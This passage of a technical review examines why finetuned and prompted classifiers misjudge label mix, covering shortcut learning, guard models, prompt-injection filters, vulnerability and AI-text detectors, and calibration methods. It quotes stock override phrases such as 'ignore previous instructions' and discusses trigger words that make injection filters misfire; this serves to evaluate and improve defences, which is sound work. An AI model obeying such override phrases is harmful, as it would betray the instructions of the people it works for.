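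The training mix still biases the decisions of such networks. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (Vo, 2025) repeated the cat and dog experiment and again found that the effect of the weights disappeared, this time after about 230 passes. Vo also removed images of one class from the training set, up to a ratio of 16 to 1, and tested on balanced data. These networks leaned towards the class with more training images. Weighting the loss did not correct this, probably because removing images takes away information about what the smaller class looks like, which a larger weight on the remaining images cannot replace. The Bayes formula is therefore a poor guide to the size of the bias in networks trained for this long.

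Language-model finetuning is usually far shorter. Chu and colleagues trained their safety filter, TWGuard, for about one pass through the data. That is closer to the early phase in which class weights worked, so the formula may describe such models better than it describes Vo's. This gives some confidence in the formula but doesn't prove it, and the size of the effect has to be measured in the finetuning experiments.

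### Evidence from finetuned language models

If finetuning adds a constant to the scores, a model trained with a smaller share of positives should have a lower FPR and a lower TPR on the same test set, but should rank the cases equally well. This can be checked with Chu and colleagues' filter. They used LoRA to tune Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier with 8 billion parameters, on two versions of their Taiwanese data. One had 16,267 prompts, 7.18% of them unsafe, and the other had 2,336, half of them unsafe. The test set had 665 prompts, 20% of them unsafe.

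As expected, the version trained on the 7.18% mix had a lower FPR and a lower TPR than the balanced version. Its FPR was 0.2% instead of 0.9% (one false positive instead of five among 532 safe prompts), and its TPR was 94.0% instead of 96.2% (125 unsafe prompts caught instead of 128 out of 133). Differences this small could easily be chance, but they are also about what one would expect from a model that separates the classes well, like the one with means of 0 and 5.

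The two training sets differ in more than their label mix, though. By their percentages, both contain about 1,170 unsafe prompts, but the larger one has some 14,000 more safe prompts. Training on more kinds of safe prompt may simply have made the model better at recognising them. The area under the precision-recall curve, which does not depend on a threshold, was 0.970 for the larger set and 0.950 for the balanced one. A constant offset in the scores could not have caused this difference. A third training set, with 1,078 prompts and none of the machine-written ones, was also about half unsafe, but the model trained on it had an FPR of 1.7%. Changing the size and content of the data at the same label mix thus raised the FPR about as much as changing the mix had.

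*AI-Based Measurement of Innovation* (Nowak, Figge and Häussler, 2025) used a larger test set and found a less balanced effect from finetuning. The study sorted app release notes into seven categories, two of which count as innovative. Innovative updates made up 43.8% of the 1,000 test notes, and the 2,000 training notes had a similar mix. The published precision and recall are enough to calculate how many notes each model flagged as innovative before and after finetuning.

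| Model | Over-prediction ratio, prompted | Over-prediction ratio, finetuned | FPR, prompted | FPR, finetuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.95 | 1.08 | 5.7% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.95 | 1.06 | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 0.66 | 1.03 | 2.5% | 7.5% |
| Mistral Large | 0.84 | 1.04 | 4.6% | 8.9% |
| Mistral Small | 0.69 | 1.00 | 3.6% | 8.7% |

The prompted models flagged too few updates, some of them by a third. After finetuning, all five flagged close to the true number. Their FPRs rose, but they all became more accurate because they missed far fewer innovative updates. Finetuning also taught them how the researchers define innovation, so the label mix can't explain all of the change. Still, this pattern is what one would expect if models learn the prevalence in their training data.

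If innovative updates made up only 5% of the notes and the error rates stayed the same, the prompted GPT-4.1 Nano would have a precision of 57% and the finetuned version 40%. The finetuned version would still find 93% of the innovative updates, against 63% for the prompted version, so precision alone could give the false impression that finetuning had damaged the model. A higher threshold could trade some of the finetuned version's recall for precision.

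When there are several classes and some are rare, a classifier trained on the real label mix may fail to recognise the rare ones. Only 15 of the 1,000 test notes were about privacy and security, and 11 about marketing. Four encoders that Nowak and colleagues finetuned on the representative training set, including BERT, missed every note in both classes. GPT-4.1, finetuned on the same mix, did much better, with F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.46 and 0.44. The low training prior therefore cannot fully explain the encoders' failure. They probably had too few examples to learn from, perhaps 30 and 22 for the two classes, whereas GPT-4.1 could recognise many such notes before any finetuning.

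Nowak and colleagues also finetuned the models on balanced sets and on representative sets of various sizes, up to 2,000 texts. The balanced sets gave the higher peak macro-F1, which averages F1 over the classes and so gives a class with 11 cases as much weight as one with 400. This is consistent with TWGuard's result, because balanced training raises recall on rare classes, which counts heavily in macro-F1. A team that mainly wants few false alarms may prefer to train on the real mix.

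### Does the training mix carry over to other data?

A model that has learned one label mix should predict too few positives in data where positives are more common. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) describe a possible example, a DeBERTa encoder they finetuned to judge whether a text is factually consistent with its source. They had found errors in the benchmark's labels and corrected the test set. Where the original label was right, 36% of the texts were consistent and the model called 35% consistent. Where the original label was wrong, 58% were consistent, but the model called only 36% consistent. Nahum and colleagues take this as a sign that the model learned a skewed prior from the flawed training labels, though they also mention that it may have overfitted to the errors.

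The second explanation must account for at least part of the gap. A model with a training prior still flags more cases when more of them are positive, as long as it can tell the classes apart. The model's accuracy figures imply a TPR of about 68% and an FPR of about 16% on the correctly labelled cases. At those rates, it would have called 46% of the mislabelled cases consistent, but it called only 36% consistent. The mislabelled cases were evidently different in kind, and probably harder, since annotators had already got them wrong. There were only about 84 of them, so the 36% is uncertain by several points.

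Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, changed the label mix of one dataset and measured the effect on others. They tuned Llama 3.2 3B with LoRA on mostly positive product reviews from the Indian retailer Flipkart. They tuned a second model on a version of the dataset in which they had raised the share of negative reviews from about 20% to 50%. They then tested both models on IMDB film reviews, half positive and half negative. Accuracy was 77.15% with the original training mix and 57.80% with the rebalanced one. The second model labelled many more film reviews negative.

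This is a large effect, and the shift towards "negative" is in the direction that a training prior would produce. However, the model trained on the original mix also leaned towards "negative" on the film reviews, although about 80% of its training reviews were positive and a training prior alone would have pushed it the other way. Krishna and colleagues suggest length as a possible reason. Unfavourable reviews on Flipkart are longer than favourable ones, so both models may have learned to treat long reviews as unfavourable, but IMDB's reviews do not differ in length in this way. Adding more unfavourable reviews to the training set could have strengthened that association as well as changing the prior, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

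They also report that rebalancing raised accuracy on a different task, detecting toxic text, from 39.10% to 50.05%. That gain is doubtful because another table in the same paper gives the first figure as 49.10%, which would reduce the improvement to about one point. Also, half of the test texts are toxic, so a model that gave the same answer every time would score 50%.

### Shifted scores or lost knowledge

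Finetuning on a skewed label mix may only shift a model's scores, or it may also destroy the model's ability to recognize the rarer classes. A developer can correct a shift afterwards, but restoring a lost ability requires new training data. *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated* (Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) investigated which of these happens to image classifiers in the most extreme case, where some classes are missing from the finetuning data altogether.

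They finetuned all the weights of a network that could recognise 1,000 kinds of object in photographs, using drawings, paintings and sketches of half of the classes in each test collection. Accuracy on those classes rose from 23.5% to 81.3%. Accuracy on the classes left out of finetuning fell from 23.8% to 3.5%, which looks like forgetting.

Two checks showed that the finetuned network could still tell apart the classes absent from its finetuning data. Mai and colleagues first ignored the network's final layer and assigned each image to the class whose average internal representation was closest. By this measure, finetuning had improved recognition of the absent classes too. They then let the complete network choose only among the absent classes, and finetuning again improved accuracy. But when all classes were available, the network gave nearly all images of the absent classes a higher score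 for some class it had been finetuned on.

Mai and colleagues addressed this by adding one constant to the scores of all the absent classes. They tried two ways of estimating it without images of those classes. One raised accuracy on the absent classes to 30.5% and left accuracy on the finetuned classes almost unchanged at 80.3%. The other raised accuracy on the absent classes to 54.0% but lowered it on the finetuned classes to 60.1%. As in the abuse example, moving the boundary between two groups helps one and hurts the other. A network finetuned on all the classes reached 69.8% on the same images, so the constant did not fully make up for the missing training data.

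An abuse filter's situation is milder, because a balanced or skewed training set still contains both classes. But the result may not carry over to language models, so it needs testing there. Mai and colleagues obtained it reliably with stochastic gradient descent, a simple training algorithm. Adam and similar algorithms noticeably degraded the network unless the learning rate and weight decay were small enough. Chu and colleagues and Krishna and colleagues both used AdamW, a variant of Adam common in language-model finetuning. A single offset also moves every score by the same amount, so it cannot help if a model scores some harmless messages as high as real abuse, for instance because it has learned to react to certain words.

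## Why finetuned models flag negatives unlike those they were trained on

A finetuned classifier can react to a word because of how its training data was collected. Researchers call this shortcut learning, where a model relies on a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no necessary connection to the label.

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses a dataset designed to produce a shortcut. It keeps only favourable restaurant reviews that mention the ambiance and unfavourable ones that do not, so a model trained on it learns to call a review favourable when it mentions ambiance. Diners also complain about ambiance, but the training set contains no such complaints to contradict the rule. Ordinary datasets can have similar gaps by accident. Shortcuts can also depend on structural and relational patterns, which *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts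 in text classifiers, looks for in addition to words.

### How missing negatives become false positives

Prompt injections are texts that try to override an AI system's instructions, often with phrases like "ignore previous instructions". Suppose developers finetune a filter on 10,000 injections and 10,000 harmless requests. The word "ignore" appears in 3,000 of the injections and 10 of the harmless requests, so 99.7% of the training texts that contain it are injections. A model that gives every such text a high score will have a low training loss. Learning that the word is suspicious only in certain sentences would reduce the loss only slightly, because there are just ten counterexamples in 20,000 texts.

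If the filter flags every text with "ignore" and 1% of the rest, its FPR on similar data is 1.1%. The developers then deploy it in a programming assistant, where 5% of harmless requests contain the word because programmers ask how to ignore a warning or a file. The FPR rises to 6%. In training, the word raised the log-odds of an injection by $\ln 300$, or 5.7. In deployment it should raise them by only $\ln 6$, or 1.8, but the model still adds 5.7. The rise in FPR comes from a change in the negatives, so it would be the same whatever the share of injections.

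*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) traces such shortcuts to the training objective of guard models, which check what goes into or comes out of a chatbot. Most guard models learn only to predict a label, so they can rely on any feature that separates the two classes in training. When Lek and colleagues revealed a prompt to several guard models a little at a time, the estimated probability that it was unsafe jumped at the words "credit card details". The position of those words could change the classification.

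A balanced benchmark can hide a shortcut because it contains few negatives. One with 1,000 positives has only 1,000 negatives. If one harmless request in 1,000 is of a kind that the filter always flags, there is a 37% chance that the benchmark contains none. A million harmless requests would contain about 1,000 of them. The larger pool makes the problem visible but doesn't change the expected FPR. The FPR rises when requests like these, which were rare or absent in the benchmark, make up a larger share of the harmless traffic.

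### From C and C++ to Java

Chen and colleagues found that a LoRA-tuned Qwen3-8B flagged safe Java code more and more often as its training on C and C++ increased. They attribute this to shortcuts. Their training data came from Juliet, a collection of synthetic programs with faulty and corrected versions of the same code. They removed comments and function names that gave away the answer. The Java test had 2,740 cases, 1,325 of them safe, and the model received the same task instructions before and after tuning.

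| Training of Qwen3-8B | Form of the Java code | TPR | FPR | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | Text | 0.830 | 0.763 | 0.653 |
| About 3,100 examples | Text | 0.948 | 0.866 | 0.688 |
| About 70,700 examples, one pass | Text | 0.960 | 0.955 | 0.673 |
| About 70,700 examples, two passes | Text | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.681 |
| About 3,100 examples | Syntax tree | 0.723 | 0.583 | 0.637 |

F1 stayed between 0.64 and 0.69 throughout, which is no reassurance, since a program that flags every case would score 0.68 on this test.

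Chen and colleagues think that tuning taught the model to treat certain function names and coding patterns in C and C++ as signs of a flaw, and that safe Java code often contains similar ones. To test this, they converted the Java code into syntax trees, which show a program's grammatical parts in nested form. The trees keep the names but change the text around them. With no further training, the lightly tuned model's FPR fell from 0.866 on the original code to 0.583 on the trees. Of its 1,147 false positives, 427 (37.2%) became correct negatives, while 53 safe cases it had previously classified correctly became false positives.

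Syntax trees did not help by themselves. The untuned model flagged 99.9% of the safe code when it was presented as syntax trees, and a model tuned on about 3,100 trees flagged 99.5%. The improvement appeared only when the model was trained on ordinary text and tested on trees, as one would expect if the change of form disrupts cues learned from text.

But the TPR also fell, from 0.948 to 0.723, so much of the improvement came from flagging less code, both vulnerable and safe. The gap between TPR and FPR was 0.07 before tuning, 0.08 after light tuning and 0.14 with syntax trees. The trees helped the model tell vulnerable code from safe code, but it still did so very poorly.

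The results for individual flaws partly support the shortcut explanation. For weak random numbers, which programmers often produce by calling a function with a recognisable name, switching to syntax trees cut the FPR from 0.771 to 0.244. For command injection, where the structure of the code matters more, the FPR fell only from 0.992 to 0.888. However, the overlap in names between the languages did not predict which categories improved. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model responds to broader patterns than single names.

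Some of the change seems to be a general tendency to answer "vulnerable". The training data contained no examples of insecure cookies, yet light tuning raised the TPR for that category from 0.083 to 0.972 and the FPR from zero to 0.807. The label mix in training is an unlikely cause, because Chen and colleagues describe Juliet as balanced, and a balanced mix would not explain why a model flags so many negatives.

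Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on 1,108 Python programs. The FPR was 0.703 before tuning, 0.858 after light tuning and 0.554 with syntax trees. For weak random numbers, it went from 0.052 to 0.562 and back to 0.052, the clearest example of a cue that tuning added and syntax trees removed. They argue that the new language itself is an unlikely cause because the Java and Python results are so similar. This argument is weaker than the evidence from the cookie and random-number results, because neither language was in the tuning data.

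The models also produced false positives before finetuning. Llama 3.1 8B's FPR was already 0.994, so tuning could hardly raise it. Of the untuned Qwen model's false positives, 93.1% remained after light tuning. But light tuning also made the model flag about two thirds of the 314 safe cases it had previously passed.

### Harmless prompts that look like attacks

Prompt-injection filters allow a more direct test of trigger words. In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) looked for words that ranked much higher by frequency in a collection of attacks than in a collection of harmless prompts. A language model and three people with security expertise narrowed down the list, and GPT-4o mini then wrote harmless sentences around the remaining words. The resulting test, NotInject, has 339 harmless prompts, each with one to three trigger words. The table converts Li and Liu's accuracy figures into error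 rates.

| Filter | FPR on other harmless prompts | FPR on NotInject | TPR on attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 73% | 99% | 97% |
| Deepset | 66% | 95% | 92% |
| Fmops | 65% | 94% | 94% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 14% | 43% | 49% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 5% | 0.3% | 28% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 9% | 13% | 79% |

The first three filters flagged most harmless prompts even without the trigger words, so their NotInject results are weak evidence that those words caused the false positives. ProtectAI v2's results are better evidence, because its false positive rate was three times as high on NotInject as on other harmless prompts. Llama Guard 3 flagged almost nothing on NotInject, but it also missed 72% of the attacks.

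Li and Liu then trained their own filter and looked for shortcuts by giving it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token cannot be an attack, so any token it flagged suggested a shortcut. They had GPT-4o mini write 1,000 harmless texts containing the flagged tokens, added these to the training data and retrained the filter from scratch. Its FPR on NotInject dropped from 36% to 13%, and its TPR on attacks rose slightly, from 76% to 77%. This result is stronger evidence for shortcuts than the syntax trees are, because adding the missing negatives reduced false positives without lowering recall, whereas a higher threshold would have lowered both.

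The label mix was not the cause here either. Only about 20% of the filter's original training examples were attacks, yet it flagged more than a third of NotInject. Its FPR rose from 25% to 36% after Li and Liu added 435 attacks in formats such as emails and tables. The extra attacks improved detection but apparently also gave the filter more features to associate with attacks.

Newer guard models do better on NotInject, though some still react to trigger words. Lek and colleagues found that Granite Guardian flagged 2 of the 113 prompts with one trigger word, 6 of those with two and 12 of those with three. Their model, LLaDA-Guard, flagged none. It learns to reconstruct the text under each label and picks the label that gives the better reconstruction, so it can't rely on a few words as easily.

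NotInject consists of sentences that a language model wrote around suspicious words, and real users may write differently. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) therefore also collected 872 harmless prompts from public datasets, all about subjects such as security or system prompts. They finetuned DeBERTa, an encoder, on a mix of 53% attacks and 47% harmless prompts. It had an F1 of 0.988 and an FPR of 1.2% on ordinary test data, but its FPR on the 872 prompts was 31%.

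These were high-confidence errors. Shire and Kim also wrote 600 harmless prompts to resemble attacks. On these and the public prompts together, one training run of DeBERTa scored 32% of prompts at 0.9 or above and 63% at 0.1 or below. No threshold brought the FPR on the public prompts down to 10% while keeping F1 at 0.95 or more; the lowest DeBERTa reached with F1 that high was 23%, averaged over five training runs. Mislabelled attacks cannot explain much of this, since only three of 200 prompts checked from the two sets were not clearly harmless.

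Shire and Kim added 419 harmless look-alikes to the training data, similar in style to the 600 they had written themselves. DeBERTa's FPR on those 600 fell from 48.1% to 0.1%, but its FPR on the public prompts barely changed, from 31.4% to 31.0%. Varying the number of added examples between 100 and 419 had no consistent effect on the FPR for public prompts. The model seems to have learned to recognise one style of harmless look-alike. Shire and Kim did not try adding examples from the public datasets, which might have worked better.

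In a simpler classifier that adds up a weight for each word or pair of words, words such as "disregard", "instructions" and "hidden" counted strongly towards classifying a prompt as an attack. Terms about overriding instructions appeared in 23% of the harmless public prompts. A request to explain why it is risky to tell a legal research tool to disregard its system prompt scored 0.72. DeBERTa's weights cannot be read in this way, so the claim that it uses the same words is an inference from its errors. Format also affected DeBERTa, which flagged 59% of public prompts with constructions such as "act as a", compared with 25% of the others.

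Shire and Kim selected the prompts by subject, so the 31% is not an estimate of the FPR on live traffic. If 2% of harmless traffic resembled these prompts and the rest resembled the ordinary test data, the overall FPR would be 1.8%. If 20% did, as might happen at a security company, it would be 7.3%.

Kholkar and Ahuja (2025), in *CAPTURE*, tested Li and Liu's retrained filter on requests to six kinds of assistant, such as a travel assistant and a shopping assistant. In five of the six, it flagged at least 98% of harmless prompts and missed at least 98% of attacks. Kholkar and Ahuja had put trigger words from NotInject into the harmless prompts and rewritten the attacks to avoid obvious ones, so a filter that relies on trigger words could misclassify both. But swapping the two labels during evaluation would also produce these numbers. Fmops raises the same suspicion because it flagged 94%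 of NotInject in Li and Liu's test but nothing in this one.

### Human writing labelled as machine text

In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fully finetuned RoBERTa, another encoder, to tell machine-written text (the positive class) from human writing, a task without obvious trigger words. Their dataset covers ten domains, including news summaries, restaurant reviews and stories. They trained on nine domains and tested on the tenth, repeating this until each domain had been left out once. The same machine generators appeared in training and testing, so the test texts differed from the training texts in subject and style.

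The detector gave 3,019 of the 5,000 human-written test texts (60.4%) a score of at least 0.95 for being machine-written. Across all test texts, it scored 99.4% at either at most 0.05 or at least 0.95, but only 69% of these near-certain classifications were correct.

The detector kept almost all of its recall but lost most of its ability to recognise human texts. About 3,080 of its near-certain answers were wrong, and 3,019 of those were human texts with a high machine score. Even allowing for rounding in the 69%, it confidently mistook at most about 2% of the machine texts for human writing.

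The detector ranked texts much better than it classified them, with an ROC-AUC that averaged 0.934 over the ten domains. With a separate threshold for each domain, set to allow an FPR of 1%, it would have caught 59% of machine texts on average, though only 27% in the worst domain. Much of the problem was therefore an upward shift in the scores of human texts, which a new threshold can partly correct. To set that threshold, a developer needs human-written texts from the new domain. On PIDS-Bench, by contrast, no threshold was good enough.

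More varied training data did not fully solve the problem. Shen and colleagues trained a detector on several benchmarks together and tested it on another. It did better than detectors without finetuning, but much worse than it did on data like its training data.

### Does finetuning damage what the model already knew?

An older explanation is that full finetuning, which updates the whole network, can distort the features learned in pretraining. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared full finetuning of image models with linear probing, which trains only the classification head. Averaged over ten datasets, full finetuning was more accurate than linear probing on images like those in training (85% against 83%) but less accurate on unfamiliar images (59% against 66%).

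Kumar and colleagues' theory uses a two-layer model, $f(x) = v^\top Bx$, where $B$ is the pretrained layer that computes features and $v$ is the head. Each training step changes $B$ only in the directions of the training inputs, so if an input $u$ is orthogonal to all of them, $Bu$ stays as it was in pretraining. But all inputs share the same head, which adapts to the new features of familiar inputs. The model then applies this changed head to the old features of unfamiliar inputs. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion.

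For example, suppose the correct output is $x_1 + x_2$ and the pretrained layer already computes this sum, so the head only has to multiply it by 1. In all the training examples, $x_2$ is zero. Linear probing learns to multiply by 1, which is correct for every input. Full finetuning, if the head starts at zero and the steps are very small, increases the head and the layer's weight on $x_1$ together. Training stops when their product is 1, with the head at about 0.79 and the weight at about 1.27. The weight on $x_2$ is still 1, so the model now outputs $x_1 + 0.79x_2$, which is correct on the training data but wrong whenever $x_2$ is not zero.

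They propose training the head first and then finetuning the whole network. The head then starts close to its final value, so the features change less. In their experiments, this raised accuracy over ordinary full finetuning by 10 percentage points on unfamiliar images and by 1 point on familiar ones. Full finetuning could do better than linear probing when the pretrained features were poorer or when the new images were very similar to the training images.

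Later work extends part of this theory to language models. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) analyses the two-step method using an approximation that simplifies the mathematics of training. It finds that training the head first also makes the head's weights larger, which helps limit later changes to the features, and it extends the analysis to LoRA. This supports the idea that the head's starting point affects how far finetuning changes a language model's features, but it does not show that feature distortion causes false positives. The theory predicts larger errors on unfamiliar inputs but not their direction, and in the small example the output is too low for positive values of $x_2$.

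### Why the errors are often false positives

The errors seem to lean towards false positives partly because of the choice of test. NotInject and the harmless prompts in PIDS-Bench contain only negatives, so a false positive is the only mistake a filter can make on them. Tests that change the positives can shift the errors towards false negatives, as Salman and colleagues' disguised spam did.

Attacks also tend to have something in common, while harmless prompts can be about anything, so a filter can do well in training by looking for signs of an attack and passing everything else. Such a filter will flag unfamiliar harmless prompts that contain those signs and miss unfamiliar attacks that lack them. But if the training negatives come from only a few sources, a model may instead learn what those sources look like and flag whatever does not match. That could be why Shen and colleagues' detector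 labelled so much human writing from new domains as machine text, though they did not identify the features it relied on.

The same finetuned model can flag many harmless prompts in one field and miss many attacks in another. Shire and Kim finetuned DistilBERT, a smaller encoder, and tested it on prompts from specialised fields. On legal text it caught 99% of attacks but flagged 25% of harmless prompts, although the 25% varied widely between training runs. On prompts about code it flagged only 3% of harmless prompts but caught just 44% of attacks.

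Some guard models miss positives much more generally. In Lek and colleagues' tests, the smallest and largest versions of ShieldGemma, with 2 and 27 billion parameters, passed about 98% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. But their average F1 on six benchmarks with both safe and unsafe examples was only about 0.35, compared with 0.85 for the best model. Their areas under the precision-recall curve were much higher, at 0.77 and 0.72, so the default threshold of 0.5 was probably too high for them.

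The base model can also influence whether a classifier leans toward false positives or false negatives. Chen and colleagues' untuned Qwen model flagged most safe Java code, but in the insecure-cookie category it passed all 31 safe examples and missed 33 of the 36 vulnerable ones.

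## What zero-shot models assume about the label mix

A zero-shot model can flag far too many cases, as the untuned Qwen3-8B did on Java code, but a benchmark's label mix is not the reason, because the benchmark doesn't change the model's weights. Finetuning an abuse filter on a benchmark that is 50% abusive instead of 5% should raise its scores by $\ln 19$ in log-odds. But if two developers, one with each benchmark, give the same instruction to the same zero-shot model, they get identical filters.

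The benchmark's label balance can still affect the classifier through the developer's choices. A threshold chosen for accuracy on balanced data suits that balance, whichever model produces the scores. The mix of labels among examples in the prompt can also affect predictions. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, found that the language model GPT-3 over-predicted labels that were common among its examples or appeared near the end of the prompt. When the prompt contained three favourable film reviews followed by an unfavourable one, GPT-3 labelled nearly 90% of a balanced test set unfavourable.

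### Why a prompted model still leans towards one answer

Some label words are more common than others in the text a model learned from. When Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-3 a balanced set of texts on 14 topics and no examples, it predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Across the topics, how often a label appeared on the web had a correlation of 0.67 with how often GPT-3 predicted it. Newer models have similar preferences. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) measured which of two label words five models preferred when the prompt had no examples. With several examples in the prompt, the models sometimes gave nearly every input the same label. In 33 of 45 such cases, it was the label the model had preferred without examples, compared with about half expected by chance.

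Many developers ask for "yes" or "no" instead of a label word, and models also tend to favour one of these answers, though not all favour the same one. *RBCorr* (2026) reports a moderate bias towards "no" in all the open models it tested. Larger and instruction-tuned models usually had less label bias. *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026) found mostly a bias towards "yes" when it tested ten models on whether French court decisions relied on a law without citing it, using deliberately hard cases. The true answer was "yes" in 44% of cases, but the models answered "yes" in 22% to 96%, or 0.5 to 2.2 times the true rate. One legal model answered "yes" 95% of the time but performed best of all after training on labelled examples, so a strong bias need not mean that a model has learned little about the subject.

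A model's "yes" can reflect a preference for the word itself, for the option printed first, or for agreeing with the proposition in the question. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these biases by reversing the question, swapping the order of the options, and replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. The study tested ten frontier models in 23 configurations on moral dilemmas and found at least one measurable bias in every configuration. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible bias, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning leaned towards the word "no" by 0.70 but had no clear preference for either verdict. GPT-5.6 Luna had almost no preference between the words but leaned towards the affirmative verdict by 0.42. The newest models were not the least biased. The sizes of these biases may not carry over from moral dilemmas to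 moderation, but the result is a reason to check a yes/no classifier with the question reversed.

Safety training can also bias a zero-shot model. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, describes experiments by Zhang (2025) in which Llama 2 Chat and GPT-3.5 called too many texts abusive. Zhang attributes this to training on human feedback that rewards caution. Flan-T5 and OPT-IML, which had learned to follow instructions from large collections of tasks, called too few texts abusive. Zhang's explanation is that most examples in those collections were negative. If that is right, a zero-shot model can still inherit a label mix, but from its general training rather than the developer's benchmark.

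A model also has to infer how broadly the annotators applied a class. In *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026), three prompted models sorted reports of attacks by type. On bombings, Gemini 3 Flash matched the finetuned models. On the leftover category "Unknown", the prompted models had F1 scores between 0.03 and 0.09, compared with 0.61 and 0.65 for two finetuned encoders. The name "Unknown" doesn't indicate when human coders gave up on assigning a more specific label.

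### The implicit prior

All these leanings affect how much probability a model gives each class on average. That average is the implicit prior. For $n$ unlabelled inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ from the task, it is

$$\hat{\pi}(y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p(y \mid x_i),$$

where $p(y \mid x_i)$ is the probability the model gives to label $y$ for input $x_i$. Iqbal and colleagues use this formula with a small constant added, so that no class gets a prior of exactly zero.

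If a model is calibrated, its implicit prior equals the true share of each class in the sample, so a large gap between the two proves that the model is miscalibrated. A close match is only weak evidence that the model classifies well. For example, a filter that gives every message a 5% chance of being abusive has a perfect implicit prior when 5% of messages are abusive, but it can't distinguish abusive messages from the rest.

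In October 2026, Iqbal and colleagues published implicit priors for three typed decision models, as part of the resampling experiments described in the next section. On sentences from financial news, Jev put 41.0% of its probability on the neutral class and Nimble-9B put 22.7%, while the class made up 59.5% of the data. On a hate-speech dataset with three classes, all three models put between 44% and 58% on hate speech, which made up 30.9%. But on a set of questions sorted into six types, Jev's implicit prior was within 5.2 percentage points of the true share for every type.

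Further training on other tasks can change a model's lean toward a label. Nimble-9B is Qwen3.5-9B with a LoRA adapter trained on 2,676 synthetic decisions. Qwen3.5-9B called 159 of the 565 neutral test sentences favourable, while Nimble-9B called 285 favourable. The annotators labelled the sentences from an investor's point of view, and Iqbal and colleagues suggest that the synthetic data may have taught Nimble-9B a different idea of good financial news.

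The name "prior" is slightly misleading, because the implicit prior is not a constant stored in the model. With two classes, it is

$$\hat{\pi} = \pi\,m_1 + (1-\pi)\,m_0,$$

where $m_1$ is the model's average score on positives and $m_0$ its average score on negatives. Under label shift $m_1$ and $m_0$ stay the same, so the implicit prior moves with the prevalence, but by less than it should unless the model separates the classes perfectly.

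In *VRLLM*, Dou, Jain and colleagues at Visa (2026) asked frontier models to score 10,000 card transactions, 10% of which belonged to a positive class that the company does not disclose. GPT-6 Astra's scores averaged 0.26 on positives and 0.09 on negatives. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, the averages were 0.92 and 0.83. The table shows the implicit priors calculated from these averages for other prevalences.

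| True share of positives | Implicit prior, GPT-6 Astra | Implicit prior, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% | 83% |
| 10% (the test) | 11% | 84% |
| 50% | 18% | 88% |

GPT-6 Astra's average score nearly matches the 10% share of positives in the test, but Dou and colleagues chose that share, and positives are extremely rare in Visa's real data. If one transaction in a thousand were positive, the average score would be about 90 times too high. The model's scores seem to reasonably reflect that such transactions are unusual, but it can't infer from single transactions how unusual they are in this particular stream.

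The other models' scores varied widely. The three best-ranked models had average scores between 0.06 and 0.11. Mid-ranked models such as Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 gave most transactions a score near 0.02 and a minority a score above 0.85. Perplexity Decider, a typed decision model, gave 99.9% of transactions a score between 0.59 and 0.69. A threshold of 0.5 would therefore flag nearly all of them, giving an over-prediction ratio of about 10. A higher threshold would help little, because the model's average scores for positives and negatives differed by only 0.01.

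Newer models generally ranked the transactions better, but none of them caught any of the 1,000 positives at the false positive rate Visa allows in operation. A one-billion-parameter Llama model that Dou and colleagues tuned on billions of transactions caught 38.3% of positives on a larger test set.

### Correcting the lean with empty inputs

Zhao and colleagues had a simple idea for measuring a model's lean without any labelled data. They replaced the text in the prompt with "N/A", which contains no evidence for any class. With one prompt that contained two examples, GPT-3 still gave "N/A" a 61.8% chance of being a favourable review. Their method, contextual calibration, divides each label's probability by the probability the model gives that label on the empty input, and picks the label with the largest result:

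$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid \text{empty input})}.$$

With two classes, contextual calibration is the same as moving the threshold. In the example, it labels a review favourable only if GPT-3 gives the review more than a 61.8% chance of being favourable. Zhao and colleagues had observed that the lean typically just shifted all the scores. One prompt produced many false positives (unfavourable reviews that GPT-3 classified as favourable), but raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.68 gave 94% accuracy. Contextual calibration raised the average accuracy of GPT-3 and GPT-2 by up to 30 percentage points, depending on the task.

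Contextual calibration sets the score of an input with no evidence to 0.5. This is too high when positives are rare, because such an input should score exactly the prevalence, which is 0.05 for a stream with 5% abuse. The method therefore replaces the model's own bias toward one label with an assumed balanced label mix, the same mix a model would learn from finetuning on a balanced benchmark.

Empty inputs are also not always free of evidence. *Batch Calibration* (2023) gives the example of a model judging whether one text follows from another, which may reasonably label the two as matching if both are "N/A". Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023) found a different problem in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*. The open model GPT-J favored neither "hate" nor "neutral" when given random English words. It put 95% on "hate" when the random words came from a dataset of tweets for detecting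 hate speech, although the dataset's two classes were nearly balanced. Their explanation is that the typical vocabulary of such a dataset is associated with one label in the model's training text, just as medical vocabulary is associated with being sick.

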